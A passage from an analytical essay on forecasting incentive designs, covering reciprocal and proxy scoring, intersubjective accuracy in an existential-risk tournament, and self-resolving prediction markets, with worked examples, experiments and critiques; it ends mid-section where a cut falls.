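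Using each team's average instead of its median would, in theory, restore Anna's influence. If 49 people say 100 million and Anna says 500 million, the average is 108 million, so members of the other team do better by saying 108 million. The same reasoning then applies to 108 million, and it stops only at 500 million. But each round covers just 2% of the remaining distance, so it takes 34 rounds to get halfway. Karger and colleagues prefer the median because a few extreme forecasts can't distort it, but this also prevents a few conscientious forecasters from correcting it.

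The premise that careful people will reach the same answer is also doubtful for a ten-year programme. In the two-signal example, careful advisers reach different answers because their studies differ.

### Caring about the truth as well as the prize

Karger and colleagues also have a model in which forecasters' evidence differs. Each forecaster pays for a private estimate of the true number, θ. The estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, and more effort makes it more precise. She then submits a forecast, f, and tries to minimise

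T × (f − θ)² + M × (f − f̄)² + the cost of her effort

where f̄ is the average of everyone's forecasts. T is the weight she gives to being right for its own sake, and M is the weight that the prize gives to matching the others. Her best forecast, in the corrected form that Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, give, is a weighted average:

f = [T × (her estimate of θ) + M × (her estimate of f̄)] ÷ (T + M)

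Suppose Anna's research points to 500 million deaths. The model assumes a flat prior, meaning that the forecasters consider every number equally likely before doing any research, so Anna's best estimate of the truth is 500 million. If the others report what their own research found, their errors will cancel out and their average will equal the true number. Her best estimate of that average is therefore also 500 million, and she reports 500 million whatever the two weights are.

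Forecasters must care about the truth at least slightly. If they cared only about the prize, they could all add 100 million to their estimates and still match one another just as well. Any positive value of T rules this out.

The prize also encourages effort. If e is the precision of a forecaster's estimate (1 divided by its variance), her expected loss from error is (T + M) ÷ e. If each unit of precision takes the same effort, quadrupling T + M doubles the precision she chooses. Without the prize, the organiser could not reward precision, because nobody observes θ.

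### When forecasters share information

The model leaves out anything that all the forecasters know. In the two-signal example, they all know that the programme had a 50% chance of success before anyone studied it, and that is enough to change the result.

Suppose first that advisers care only about matching one peer under a squared-distance prize, so each states the average report she expects from the peer. Let D be the difference between the peer's report after a favourable study and his report after an unfavourable one. The chance that his study was favourable is 68% if hers was favourable and 32% if hers was unfavourable, so her two reports should differ by 0.36 × D. He reasons in the same way, so his two reports should differ by 0.36 times the difference between hers. These conditions hold together only if both differences are zero.

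There is therefore no equilibrium in which the reports depend on the studies. It is an equilibrium for all the advisers to report the same number, whatever that number is. The chain of adjustments under output agreement leads to one of these equilibria, at 50%.

Scoring advisers against the median of a large team weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. If the programme will succeed, about 80% of the team will have favourable studies, so the median report will almost certainly come from an adviser with a favourable study. An adviser puts the chance of success at 80% if her own study is favourable and 20% if it is unfavourable, so her reports in the two cases should differ by 0.6 × D instead of 0.36 × D. Since that difference is also D, the only solution is still D = 0.

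Now suppose that an adviser gives equal weight to the truth and to matching one peer. Call her report after a favourable study 50 + x. Her peer will report either 50 + x or 50 − x, and she expects him to average 50 + 0.36x. Her best report is halfway between that and the 80% she believes:

50 + x = ½ × 80 + ½ × (50 + 0.36x)

This gives x = 18.3, so she reports about 68%. (It is a coincidence that this is close to the 68% chance that her peer's study was favourable.) The same calculation for other weights gives the following reports from an adviser who believes 80%:

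| Share of weight on matching | Report if scored against one peer | Report if scored against a large team's median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| 25% | 75% | 76% |
| 50% | 68% | 71% |
| 75% | 60% | 64% |
| 90% | 54% | 57% |
| All | Any shared number | Any shared number |

If the prior is 90%, rewarding advisers for matching a peer pulls their reports towards 90%, so they understate bad news. An adviser who has seen an unfavourable study may believe that success is 69% likely, but she reports 79% if her score gives equal weight to the truth and to matching one peer.

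Basing the prize on the absolute distance from the other team's median, instead of the squared distance, can make this worse. With the 50% prior, honesty does become an equilibrium, because an adviser with a favourable study thinks the median will most likely be 80%. But with the 90% prior, an adviser with an unfavourable study thinks the other team's median will most likely be 97%, the honest forecast after a favourable study. She does best by saying 97% too, which completely hides her result.

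The government could correct the shaded reports if it knew the weights, the prior and the accuracy of the studies. But it can't observe how much each adviser cares about the truth, which probably varies between advisers. So it couldn't tell whether a report of 68% came from strong evidence and a strong wish to match, or from weaker evidence honestly reported.

*Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) had already shown that this is a general problem when people want both to be right and to match one another. Suppose every forecaster has read a published estimate of 100 million pandemic deaths, while Anna's own modelling points to 500 million. The two sources are equally reliable, so her best estimate is 300 million. If she gives equal weight to being right and to matching the others, she reports 233 million, and if she gives matching 90% of the weight, she reports 136 million.

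She does this because she can predict the others better from the published estimate than from her own modelling. She thinks the true figure is 300 million, but she expects the others' average estimate to be 200 million, since they have also read the published figure and haven't seen her work. She expects them to think everyone else's average is 150 million. Each further step in this reasoning brings the figure closer to 100 million.

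Under Morris and Shin's formula, Anna would report 500 million if there were no published estimate, as Karger and colleagues predict. A prior that isn't flat has the same effect as a published estimate, because all the forecasters share it. Assuming a flat prior is a fair approximation if private evidence is much stronger than shared evidence. If private evidence is ten times as precise, an honest forecaster gives it 91% of the weight, and a forecaster who cares equally about truth and matching still gives it 83%. For an outcome in 2036, private evidence is more likely to be the weaker kind. If it is a quarter as precise as shared evidence, the honest forecaster gives it 20% of the weight and the other forecaster gives it 11%.

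The damage is greater when an organiser averages many forecasts. Errors in private research tend to cancel out, but an error in the published estimate affects everyone. With 50 forecasters and equally reliable private and public evidence, the average would be most accurate if each forecaster gave her own research about 98% of the weight. Honest forecasters give it 50%, and those who care as much about matching others as about accuracy give it 33%. This makes the typical error in the group's average about a third larger than it would be with honest forecasts.

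The prize can also affect what people choose to study. Karger and colleagues base their model on the one in Myatt and Wallace's *Endogenous information acquisition in coordination games* (2012), but give each forecaster only one private source. In the original model, people choose among several sources. The more they want to match one another, the fewer sources they consult and the more public those sources are. They also pay attention to the clearest sources, even if these are not very accurate. A larger prize might therefore lead forecasters to spend more time on the same well-known report.

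None of this matters if the forecasters have no private evidence. Each forecaster's best estimate of the truth is then also their best guess of what the others will say, and Morris and Shin find that better public information always helps in that case. Reciprocal scoring looks most suitable for questions where the relevant facts are public and the difficulty is working out what they imply. The teams may still all misread those facts in the same way, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge in their 2022 report that agreement may reflect "shared misconceptions".

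### Expected bias, private facts, laziness and cheating

Karger and colleagues concede that reciprocal scoring is not "knave-proof", and discuss four ways in which forecasters might depart from honesty.

Forecasters may adjust for the other team's expected bias. A forecaster who thinks the others are too optimistic about pandemics may lower her forecast to match theirs. Karger and colleagues reply that this won't improve her score if everyone on the other team has a strong record, since superforecasters have been well calibrated on many kinds of questions. But those questions resolved fairly quickly, and the superforecasters' record may not carry over to questions about the next century. A forecaster's beliefs about the other team also affect her forecast even if they are false. Suppose everyone wrongly expects the other team's forecast to be 100 million too low. With a flat prior and equal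 weights on truth and matching, each forecaster will report 50 million less than she believes, so both teams' forecasts will in fact be too low. The 2022 report accepts that the method works only if each team assumes that the other is purely trying to find the truth.

Forecasters may also ignore private information. Karger and colleagues give the example of someone who has read an important article in a language that few others know. If she expects the other team to miss it, she does best by leaving it out of her forecast. They propose using large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so she should assume that the other team knows about it.

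This calculation depends heavily on its assumptions. If each forecaster has a 1% chance of finding the article, a team of 50 misses it 61% of the time. If each has a 10% chance, a team of 12 misses it 28% of the time. The assumption that forecasters' chances are independent matters even more. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the article is in a database that forecasters use. If it is, each forecaster has a 20% chance of finding it; otherwise, nobody can. Each person still has a 10% chance overall, but the team misses the article about half the time.

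Finding the article is also not enough, because the team's median won't move much until the article changes about half of the members' forecasts. Suppose a lawyer knows that the vaccination programme's legal authority may lapse, and that this fact would lower a well-informed team's forecast from 80% to 50%. If she thinks the other team has a 50% chance of finding and using the fact, her best forecast under the squared-distance prize is 65%. If she thinks the chance is 10%, it is 77%. The prize rewards her for revealing the fact only to the extent that the other team would have found it without her. Lehmann is right that scoring against a group gives a stronger incentive to reveal private information than scoring against one person, but the incentive is weakest for facts that only one person knows.

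Laziness is a third concern, and Karger and colleagues admit that it is hard to police. They suggest choosing people who value their reputation for rigour, requiring everyone to contribute visibly to team discussions, and holding a competition within each team for the best written reasoning, with outside judges. These measures may well work, but they rely on people assessing the quality of the work directly, which an organiser could do without reciprocal scoring. Concern for reputation can also encourage conformity because, as Keynes observed, failing conventionally is better for a reputation than succeeding unconventionally.

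In the flat-prior model, one forecaster's laziness does not reduce another's incentive to work, because even careless estimates average out to the truth if their errors are independent. In practice, lazy forecasters are likely to run the same Google search and make the same error. A careful forecaster who expects this would score better by running that search herself.

Finally, forecasters might cheat by coordinating with a friend on the other team. Karger and colleagues propose keeping team membership anonymous, monitoring discussions, and using more than two teams. Using the median also helps, since one friend can hardly move the median of 50 forecasts. But the friend could still reveal what the median is likely to be, and a forecaster who knows that doesn't need to do any research. Karger and colleagues also suggest scoring forecasters against randomly chosen individuals on other teams,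 which would make it harder to know whom to collude with. In the two-signal example, however, this would pull reports further towards the shared prior. With equal weights on truth and matching, an adviser who believes 80% would report 68% instead of 71%.

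## Experiments with reciprocal and proxy scoring

In theory, paying forecasters to match one another pulls their reports towards what everybody already knows. The strength of this pull depends on how much they care about being right and what they expect of the other team, which only experiments can measure. Karger and colleagues ran two experiments. In one, forecasters predicted events less than a month away, so the researchers could check the forecasts against the outcomes. In the other, they predicted the effects of pandemic policies, which nobody will ever be able to check.

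### Online participants scored against superforecasters

In early June 2021, 1,479 people took an online survey about what would happen on 30 June. The ten questions covered topics such as the oil price, the number of people vaccinated in India and the highest temperature in Central Park. For each, participants gave a best guess and four more figures to show how uncertain they were. The researchers gave them a link to past data and asked them to spend up to five minutes on each question. They later excluded 195 people who had rushed, failed attention checks or given impossible answers, which left 1,284.

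The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups, each with five prizes of $100. In the "Brier" group, the prizes were for the forecasts closest to the outcomes. In the reciprocal group, they were for the forecasts closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. In the third group, a lottery determined who won the prizes, and participants knew that nobody would score their forecasts. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions.

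| Group | People | Median error, best guess | Median error, all five figures | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unscored | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Reciprocal | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Brier | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

The errors are squared distances from the outcome, and lower is better. Zero is the unscored group's average and one unit is its standard deviation. (The typical unscored participant is below zero because a few wild forecasts raise the average.)

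On best guesses, the reciprocal group did about as well as the Brier group (p = 0.40), and both did significantly better than the unscored group, closing about a third of the gap between unscored participants and superforecasters. This is the most direct evidence that a score available before the outcome can improve forecasts about as much as one available only afterward.

The evidence is weaker when comparing average errors instead of medians. The reciprocal group's average was 0.12 better than the unscored group's, with a standard error of about 0.07, just short of conventional significance. The Brier group's average was another 0.06 better, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07 in the reciprocal group's favour to 0.19 in the Brier group's. A smaller pilot nearly a year earlier also found no significant difference between the two methods.

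When the researchers used all five figures, the Brier group did significantly better than the reciprocal group (p = 0.03). Lehmann calls the difference insignificant, which is true only of the best guesses. But the five-figure measure adds up the squared distance of each figure from the outcome, so a participant does best by bunching all five around her best guess, however uncertain she is. Judging by the group medians, the Brier group gave narrower ranges on eight questions and equally wide ones on the other two. Its advantage may therefore reflect narrower ranges rather than better judgment.

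### A panel with its own reason to be accurate

Lehmann's main objection is that participants in the reciprocal group were predicting the judgments of a separate panel, not one another's. They had good reason to think this panel more accurate than themselves, so its judgments could stand in for the truth. Lehmann therefore considers the experiment closer to a test of proxy scoring with a strong panel than to a test of reciprocal scoring.

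The panel's own incentives strengthen this objection. The superforecasters could win prizes for being close to the outcomes, so they had no reason to guess what anyone else would say, and the circular guessing that Keynes described could not arise. A government that wants forecasts for 2036 can recruit a panel with a strong record, but it can't pay the panel for accuracy until 2036.

The researchers also told the reciprocal group that the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible. As in the truth serum experiments, this makes it hard to separate the effect of the payment from that of the assurance. The forecasts suggest that participants took the advice. The reciprocal group could win prizes for matching the superforecasters, but its median best guess was closer to theirs than the Brier group's was on only three of the ten questions. For COVID-19 cases in New York, the superforecasters'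 median was 165, the Brier group's was 217, and the reciprocal group's was 243, the same as the unscored group's.

Participants therefore seem to have forecast the events instead of studying the superforecasters, which is what reciprocal scoring is meant to encourage. But the experiment can't show what happens when people have the time and motivation to work out how to exploit the score. Lehmann suggests that skilled forecasters may respond differently and may be better at colluding.

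It also did not test whether people reveal private information. Everyone had the same link and a few minutes to search, so it is unlikely that many participants knew anything important that the panel did not. Matching other people's answers does little harm when all the relevant facts are public, but it could hide what the lawyer alone knows about the vaccination programme's legal risk.

### Other tests of proxy scoring

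Atanasov and co-authors (2025) also compared proxy scoring with the alternatives, using judgments about unlikely events. Lehmann reports that proxy scoring made people significantly more accurate than simply asking them did, and that it did as well as the Brier score.

Proxy scoring suits unlikely events because their outcomes provide little evidence about who forecast better. Suppose a disaster has a 0.1% chance of happening, and one adviser says 0.1% while another says 1%. If it doesn't happen, their Brier scores differ by less than 0.0001. The better adviser's expected lead would reach twice its standard error only after about 200 independent questions like this. Someone who said 0% every time would beat them both unless a disaster occurred. Scoring against a panel's estimate can separate the two advisers on a single question, but it will favour the worse adviser if the panel also says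 1%.

Court and co-authors (2018) asked 167 people to forecast the box office revenues of films in Australia and paid them more the closer they came to the median forecast. According to Lehmann, participants did better than random guessing, but they were much more accurate on other questions, where the researchers compared their forecasts with the actual revenues. Those questions may have been easier, and it isn't clear how well participants understood what the payment rewarded. The study shows that people paid to match the median can produce informative forecasts, but without a control group it can't show whether the payment helped.

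Other researchers have applied proxy scores to existing forecasts to see whether the scores can identify skilled forecasters early, which would save a lot of time. *the forecasting proficiency test*, a blog post by a participant in one of the original superforecasting tournaments, estimates that it takes around 100 questions to tell skill from luck, and says that building such a record took nine months. On data from a large geopolitical tournament, Witkowski and colleagues found that proxy scoring was competitive with ordinary scoring when there were few questions.

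A 2023 study by Atanasov, Karger and Tetlock used ordinary scores for resolved questions and proxy scores for the rest. Across two past tournaments, the combination predicted forecasters' eventual accuracy better than their track records did, though the advantage shrank as more questions resolved. Lehmann points out that the proxy scores worked extremely well in one tournament and hardly at all in the other, and that the study doesn't explain why.

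Hege and Kutyniok (2026), in *Proxy Scoring Enables Benchmarking LLM Forecasters Without Waiting for Outcomes*, applied the same idea to language models by scoring each model's forecasts against a combination of other models' forecasts. Testing a model on past events is unreliable because it may have seen the answers in training, and testing it on future events means waiting for the outcomes. On existing data, the proxy scores correlated strongly with Brier scores. They predicted a model's future performance almost as well as its past Brier scores did, and varied less over time.

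The results depended heavily on how the researchers combined the forecasts. Simple averages and medians could perform poorly. The method that worked consistently was to average the forecasts' log-odds (the logarithm of the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) and then move the result further from 50%. If three models forecast 80% and one forecasts 20%, the simple average is 65%. Averaging the log-odds gives 67%, and doubling that average log-odds gives 80%.

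Lehmann calls tests on old forecasts a "fruitless exercise" for showing that a scoring method makes people honest, because the forecasters were not responding to that method. The criticism also applies once forecasters know that the proxy score will decide their pay or influence, or once a developer starts training a model to raise it, but not when the scores are used to find skilled forecasters among people who have already answered.

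### Two teams and thirteen pandemic policies

Karger and colleagues' other experiment used reciprocal scoring in its full form. In the summer of 2020 they recruited two teams of a dozen forecasters with strong records, 22 of whom were in the final sample. Each forecaster predicted how many Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2020 and in 2021. They then predicted the deaths again under each of eleven policies and two bundles of policies. The drop from their first prediction was their estimate of the lives each would save.

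The forecasters worked alone for four days, then spent the rest of the two weeks sharing research and arguing within their teams. They expected a bundle that combined a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives, with a median estimate of 48,000 in 2020. The separate estimates for its three parts add up to about 65,000, so they expected the measures' effects to overlap. They expected a $20 billion prize for a vaccine to save nobody that year.

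The two teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 (1 would be a perfect match). The correlation was lower for the optimistic (0.60) and pessimistic (0.74) ends of the forecasts. The agreement suggests that the ranking did not depend much on which dozen skilled forecasters the researchers asked, which is the minimum a government should want before acting on such a ranking.

Agreement is much weaker evidence that the ranking was right, because the researchers were paying the teams to agree. Both teams could also read the same epidemiological models and news reports. Part of the order follows from logic, since a ban on gatherings of more than 10 people covers every gathering that a ban on more than 50 would. The experiment also had no comparison group without reciprocal scoring, so it can't show that the method produced the agreement or improved the forecasts.

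### Where the forecasts could be compared with events

Only the baseline forecasts could be compared directly with what happened, and they were far too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the actual number was about 379,000. For 2021 the median was 110,212, but about 317,000 people had already died by late September. The typical forecaster had given only a 5% chance that deaths for the whole year would exceed 300,000.

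This shows that agreement among forecasters doesn't guarantee accuracy, but not that reciprocal scoring made the forecasts worse. The same people might have been just as wrong if the researchers had scored them against the outcome, and the two years aren't independent tests because they belong to the same pandemic. If the forecasters underestimated every policy's effect in the same proportion, their ranking of the policies could still be right, but their estimates of lives saved would be too low. The 48,000 for the best bundle is 17% of the forecast total for 2020, and 17% of the actual total would be about 65,000. An error of that size could change whether a costly policy seems worthwhile.

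No outcome can test the policy forecasts, so Karger and colleagues compared them with later statistical studies of similar policies.

| Policy | Median estimate of lives saved in 2020 | Later studies |
|---|---|---|
| Three-week stay-at-home order | 27,500 | Weak evidence of benefit relative to other measures |
| Mask mandate | 20,750 | Stricter mask rules probably did more than closing schools and universities |
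| Closing schools | 15,000 | Probably did less than stricter mask rules |
| Federal contact tracing | 8,500 | Among the measures with the weakest evidence |
| Ban on gatherings of more than 50 | 7,500 | Limits on gatherings of more than 30 were among the least effective measures |

Most of the comparisons favour the forecasters, but the one for the policy they ranked highest does not. Karger and colleagues reply that the stay-at-home order in their study was stricter than many of the orders and recommendations that took effect in the United States, and that stricter orders were part of successful responses in countries such as China and Australia. They may be right, but if a difference in definition can explain a mismatch, similar differences also weaken the matches. For example, some of the later studies measured infections instead of deaths, and the gathering limits came from 114 areas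 of Europe. Karger and colleagues describe such comparisons as "sanity checks".

They also asked the forecasters, anonymously, whether they had reported what they believed. Of the 19 who completed the survey, 12 said they always had and seven said they sometimes had not. Those seven put the average difference between their beliefs and their reports at about 15%, which Karger and colleagues call minimal. On a forecast of 280,000 deaths, 15% is 42,000 deaths, more than the forecasters expected any single policy to prevent. But if a forecaster skewed her baseline and policy forecasts in the same direction, much of the difference would cancel out when one was subtracted from the other to estimate the policy's effect.

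Their reasons closely resemble the departures from honesty that the method's designers had foreseen. Four forecasters thought the other team might be biased, and three thought they had information it lacked. Five believed they could spot patterns in how people would answer. The most common reason, which seven gave, was that their own team's median was a good guide to the other team's median, even if it was inaccurate. The platform displayed their own team's median after the first four days, so forecasters could easily move towards it. The theory predicts this kind of shading, although most forecasters said they had resisted it.

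### Predicting other people's views of existential risk

In 2022 Karger and colleagues proposed using intersubjective accuracy more widely in forecasts of existential risk. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this the same year in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October, 169 people, about half superforecasters and half experts, estimated the chances of global disasters over the rest of the century.

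Hadshar, in a summary written with the institute, explains that it measured intersubjective accuracy for dates after 2030 by asking participants for their own forecasts and, separately, for predictions of what the superforecasters and the experts would say. The closer their predictions were, the higher their scores. In Karger and colleagues' two earlier experiments, participants gave a single number as both forecast and prediction. Asking for two numbers lets a forecaster report an unusual belief without lowering her score, but the score then doesn't directly reward her for taking care over her own forecast. It measures how well she predicts other people's opinions, and the organiser has to decide what to infer from that about her judgment of the world.

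The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the people best at predicting others' views gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source. The difference could be large, as it was for AI. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the population falling below 5,000.

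| Median estimate of risk from AI by 2100 | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Superforecasters in the top fifth at predicting others | 1.82% | 0.088% |
| All AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| AI experts in the top fifth at predicting others | 3% | 0.24% |

Only five AI experts were in the top fifth. Counting only their forecasts would cut the experts' estimate of extinction risk to less than a tenth of what it was.

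One explanation is skill, since a person who has understood the arguments on every side may be better at predicting both what people think and what will happen. Hadshar cites evidence that intersubjective accuracy is associated with accuracy on short-range questions, though it is unclear whether this holds for forecasts out to 2100. The pattern also appears among superforecasters and experts separately, so it does not arise simply because superforecasters are both more sceptical and better at the task.

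The other explanation is that high scorers held opinions close to the majority's. People tend to treat their own opinions as evidence of what others think, as the truth serum assumes, so someone with a typical opinion can predict the group well without special insight. Since the typical superforecaster thought extinction unlikely, people who agreed had an advantage. Suppose the score depends on distance in percentage points, and two participants assume that superforecasters share their own estimates of the risk of extinction from AI. One whose estimate is 0.1% misses the superforecasters' median of 0.38% by 0.28 points, while one whose estimate is 10% misses it by 9.62. The second participant scores far worse, whichever of them is right about AI.

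Familiarity with one another may also have helped the superforecasters. They scored higher than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small social group whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. This could mean that the superforecasters were skilled, since they matched the experts on the experts' own views, or that the experts, who came from several fields, didn't know one another's views well enough to have an advantage.

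If a government weights its advisers by intersubjective accuracy and the score measures skill, the weights should improve the combined forecast. If the score instead measures closeness to the majority, the weights will reduce the influence of anyone with an unusual warning and make the other advisers look more united than the evidence justifies. Researchers could test whether the score measures more than closeness to the majority by comparing people whose own forecasts were equally far from the group's median. It does if those who were better at predicting others were also more accurate on questions that have since resolved.

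## How self-resolving markets pay forecasters by the last forecast

Under reciprocal scoring, the two teams can't see each other's forecasts, so an adviser does best to leave out whatever she thinks the other team doesn't know. A self-resolving market shows each forecaster's report to later forecasters, so they can use her evidence. In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) proposed paying each forecaster for how much she moved a running forecast towards the last forecast.

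### The payment rule

1. The operator publishes an opening forecast, such as 50%.
2. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier reports and states her own probability once.
3. After every report, the market ends with a small fixed probability.
4. When it ends, the operator pays the last few forecasters a flat fee. It pays everyone else by how much she improved on the previous forecast, treating the last forecast as if it were the truth.

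Let q₀ be the previous forecast, q the adviser's own and r the last one. Her payment is

r × ln(q ÷ q₀) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q) ÷ (1 − q₀))

If r were 1 or 0, this would be her improvement on the previous forecaster's logarithmic score. Some ordinary prediction markets pay that improvement once the outcome is known. When r is between 0 and 1, the formula averages her improvements under success and failure, using r as the probability of success. The average logarithmic penalty of one forecast, calculated using another forecast's probabilities, is called cross-entropy.

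Suppose an adviser moves the forecast from 50% to 70%. Then ln(0.7 ÷ 0.5) is 0.336 and ln(0.3 ÷ 0.5) is −0.511.

| Last forecast | Calculation | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.8 × 0.336 − 0.2 × 0.511 | +0.17 |
| 50% | 0.5 × 0.336 − 0.5 × 0.511 | −0.09 |

She breaks even if the last forecast is about 60%. If everyone repeats 50%, both logarithms are ln(1), or zero, so nobody earns anything. But under peer prediction, advisers who always gave the same answer earned more than honest ones.

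### Why the last forecast can stand in for the truth

Under the payment formula, an adviser maximizes her expected payment by reporting the average value she expects for the last forecast. The design therefore works if that average equals her own belief.

If a forecaster's peer can't see her report, she shades it towards the shared prior, as with output agreement. Suppose instead that, in the two-signal example, she reports 80% after a favourable study and the peer sees her report before adding his own study. He moves to 94.1% if his study is favourable and to 50% if it is not. She gives his study a 68% chance of being favourable, so she expects his forecast to average 0.68 × 94.1% + 0.32 × 50%, or 80%. However many honest forecasters follow, she expects the last forecast to average 80%, because she can't predict whether their evidence will raise or lower it on average.

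Letting later forecasters see her report creates a different temptation, to mislead them. Srinivasan and colleagues give an example in which the opening forecast is 50% and the first forecaster's evidence puts her at either 49% or 99%. The second forecaster has almost no evidence of his own. If she is at 49% and says so, she earns about 0.0002 points. If she says 99% instead, he believes her, the market closes near 99%, and she earns 0.64.

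To prevent this, the operator scores her only against someone who has seen plenty of evidence that she hasn't. Suppose an adviser in the two-signal example has an unfavourable study, believes 20% and falsely reports 80%. If one more adviser follows, she expects the last forecast to average 64%. If ten follow, she expects it to average 24%, because their studies outweigh her false report. She then earns more by reporting honestly, since 80% would probably be far from the last forecast.

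This is also why the last few forecasters get a flat fee, since too little new evidence arrives after their reports. How many forecasters get the flat fee depends on how informative the evidence is. Srinivasan and colleagues prove a limit on how far a false report can pull the expected last forecast away from the adviser's true belief. With studies that are right 80% of the time, the limit is 0.94 × 0.8ᵏ, where k is the number of later forecasters. Keeping the limit below one percentage point takes 21 later forecasters, or 461 if the studies are right only 55% of the time.

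A forecaster who knew she was among the last would have no financial reason to be careful, so the operator keeps the end of the market unpredictable. Suppose the operator needs 21 later reports to score each forecaster and wants to score about 30 forecasters. Srinivasan and colleagues' formula then gives the market a 1 in 51 chance of ending after each report, so it runs for an average of 51 reports. Each forecaster has a 66% chance of being scored. If the operator has people it trusts to be honest without a financial incentive, it can put them last instead.

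Scoring everyone against the same last forecast delays payment, but it prevents a way of gaming the scores. If the operator paid sooner by scoring each forecaster against the one who comes, say, 20 places later, forecasters could alternate between 1% and 99%. Each would match the person 20 places later, appear to correct a huge error by the person before, and earn 4.5 points. Using the same last forecast for everyone also limits the total payout, because the payments add up to the last scored forecast's improvement over the opening one. With an opening forecast of 50%, they can't total more than 0.69 points, plus the flat fees.

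The operator could also run two separate markets and score the forecasts in each against the other's last forecast. A forecaster then couldn't mislead the person whose forecast sets her score, but she would again be tempted to shade her forecast towards the prior, though much less than with a single peer. If the other market's last forecast draws on ten studies, an adviser who believes 80% expects it to average 78.5%. Each market would also collect only half the evidence.

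### What the theorem assumes

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an approximate equilibrium if enough forecasters report after each person the operator scores. As long as everyone else is honest and believes the earlier reports, nobody can expect to gain more than a small amount, ε, by lying. The operator can make ε as small as it likes by requiring more later reports.

The proof assumes that forecasters share a prior, which lets each work out the evidence behind a report. Without a shared prior, a report of 80% could come from someone who started at 50% and saw a favourable study, or from someone who started at 94% and saw an unfavourable one. Later forecasters should raise their estimates in the first case and lower them in the second.

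Forecasters must also be fully rational, know that the others are, and care only about their average payment. A real panel will include people who misread the evidence, and one of them may come last. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest averaging several of the final forecasts to reduce this risk. Caution about losses is harder to remove. The adviser who moved the forecast from 50% to 70% loses 0.51 points if the final forecast is near zero, so she may prefer to repeat 50% and risk nothing.

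The third assumption is that signals are independent given the outcome. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that the corresponding guarantee for ordinary prediction markets also depends on it. If all the advisers know they have read the same pilot study, the market still works well, because the first moves the forecast to 80% and the others repeat it and earn nothing. But if each wrongly thinks the others have read different studies, the forecast climbs to 94%, then 98%, and on towards certainty. The second adviser earns about 0.16 points for counting the same study again.

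The lawyer who knows that the programme's legal authority may lapse is in a better position here than under reciprocal scoring, because later forecasters can see that something has made her pessimistic, although they can't see what. If she lowers the forecast from 80% to 50%, her report looks like a response to another unfavourable vaccine study. Four favourable studies, which have no bearing on the legal risk, would then raise the forecast to 99.6%, and she would lose 0.46 points despite being right. Asking forecasters to publish their reasons would help, although the theorem doesn't cover this.

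A large pool of informed people is probably the hardest requirement for a government to meet. Few governments could find 51 specialists on one vaccination programme, let alone several hundred. Adding people who know nothing doesn't help, because the proof requires each forecaster to have a minimum amount of new evidence.

It also assumes that advisers already have their evidence, which is a problem if they have to pay for their own studies. When the forecast is at 50%, a study raises an adviser's expected payment by 0.19 points, so the government can cover a $100 study by paying about $519 a point. After three favourable studies the forecast is at 98.5%, and another study adds only 0.013 points, so the government would have to pay about $8,000 a point to cover it. The later forecasters therefore have the least reason to gather evidence, even though their evidence is supposed to give earlier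 forecasters a reason to report honestly. Srinivasan and colleagues leave accounting for forecasters' effort to future work.

### The bubble objection

The payment formula does not refer to the vaccination programme. Lehmann raises this objection to an earlier, simpler design that settles at the market's closing price. He calls such a market "a bubble without a fundamental value" and sees little reason to expect it to work, other than people's general preference for telling the truth.

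Suppose the forecast has drifted to 90% because people have been copying one another, and an adviser has good evidence that the true chance is 20%. In an ordinary market, which pays by the actual outcome, moving the forecast to 20% would earn her 1.36 points on average. In a self-resolving market, the same move loses her 1.15 points if the people after her return the forecast to 90%. If she expects them to, she does better by leaving the forecast alone.

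Srinivasan and colleagues reply that an honest market has an anchor, since the last forecast combines everyone's evidence. They accept that a market in which everyone repeats the same number is also an equilibrium, but argue that it has little appeal because it pays nothing. However, it pays nothing only if that number is the opening forecast. If the market opens at 50% and everyone settles on 90%, the first person to forecast 90% earns 0.37 points and the rest earn nothing. She could share her earnings with the others without any of them having to do a study.

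The reply therefore removes most of the reward for joining a bubble but leaves the penalty for trying to end one. It would help if the government promised to settle a random tenth of its markets by what had happened in 2036. The adviser who believes 20% would then do best by reporting 83% (0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 90%), even if she expected everyone else to stay at 90%. Repeating 90% would no longer be an equilibrium, and later forecasters with similar evidence could lower the forecast further.

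Another danger is that advisers who want the programme funded may inflate their forecasts. If a tenth of the forecasters report 99% regardless of what they know, there is roughly a one in ten chance that one of them comes last and sets everyone's pay.

Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018), in *Self-resolving information markets*, defend the simpler design. They argue that traders need to predict what others will bet on, and the one thing they can all see is the question. Traders may therefore bet as if the facts were going to settle the market. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams compare this to the stock market, where investors pay attention to a company's performance although they earn money from changes in the share price. But shares also give their owners a claim on the company's profits, and a self-resolving market has no equivalent.

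### Experiments with simpler designs

Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams tested their argument with six participants, who estimated the share of black balls in an urn. In each of ten rounds, three people traded in an ordinary market that settled at the true share, and the other three traded in a market that settled at its closing price. Participants received five random draws a minute apart, and each market closed at a time they could not predict.

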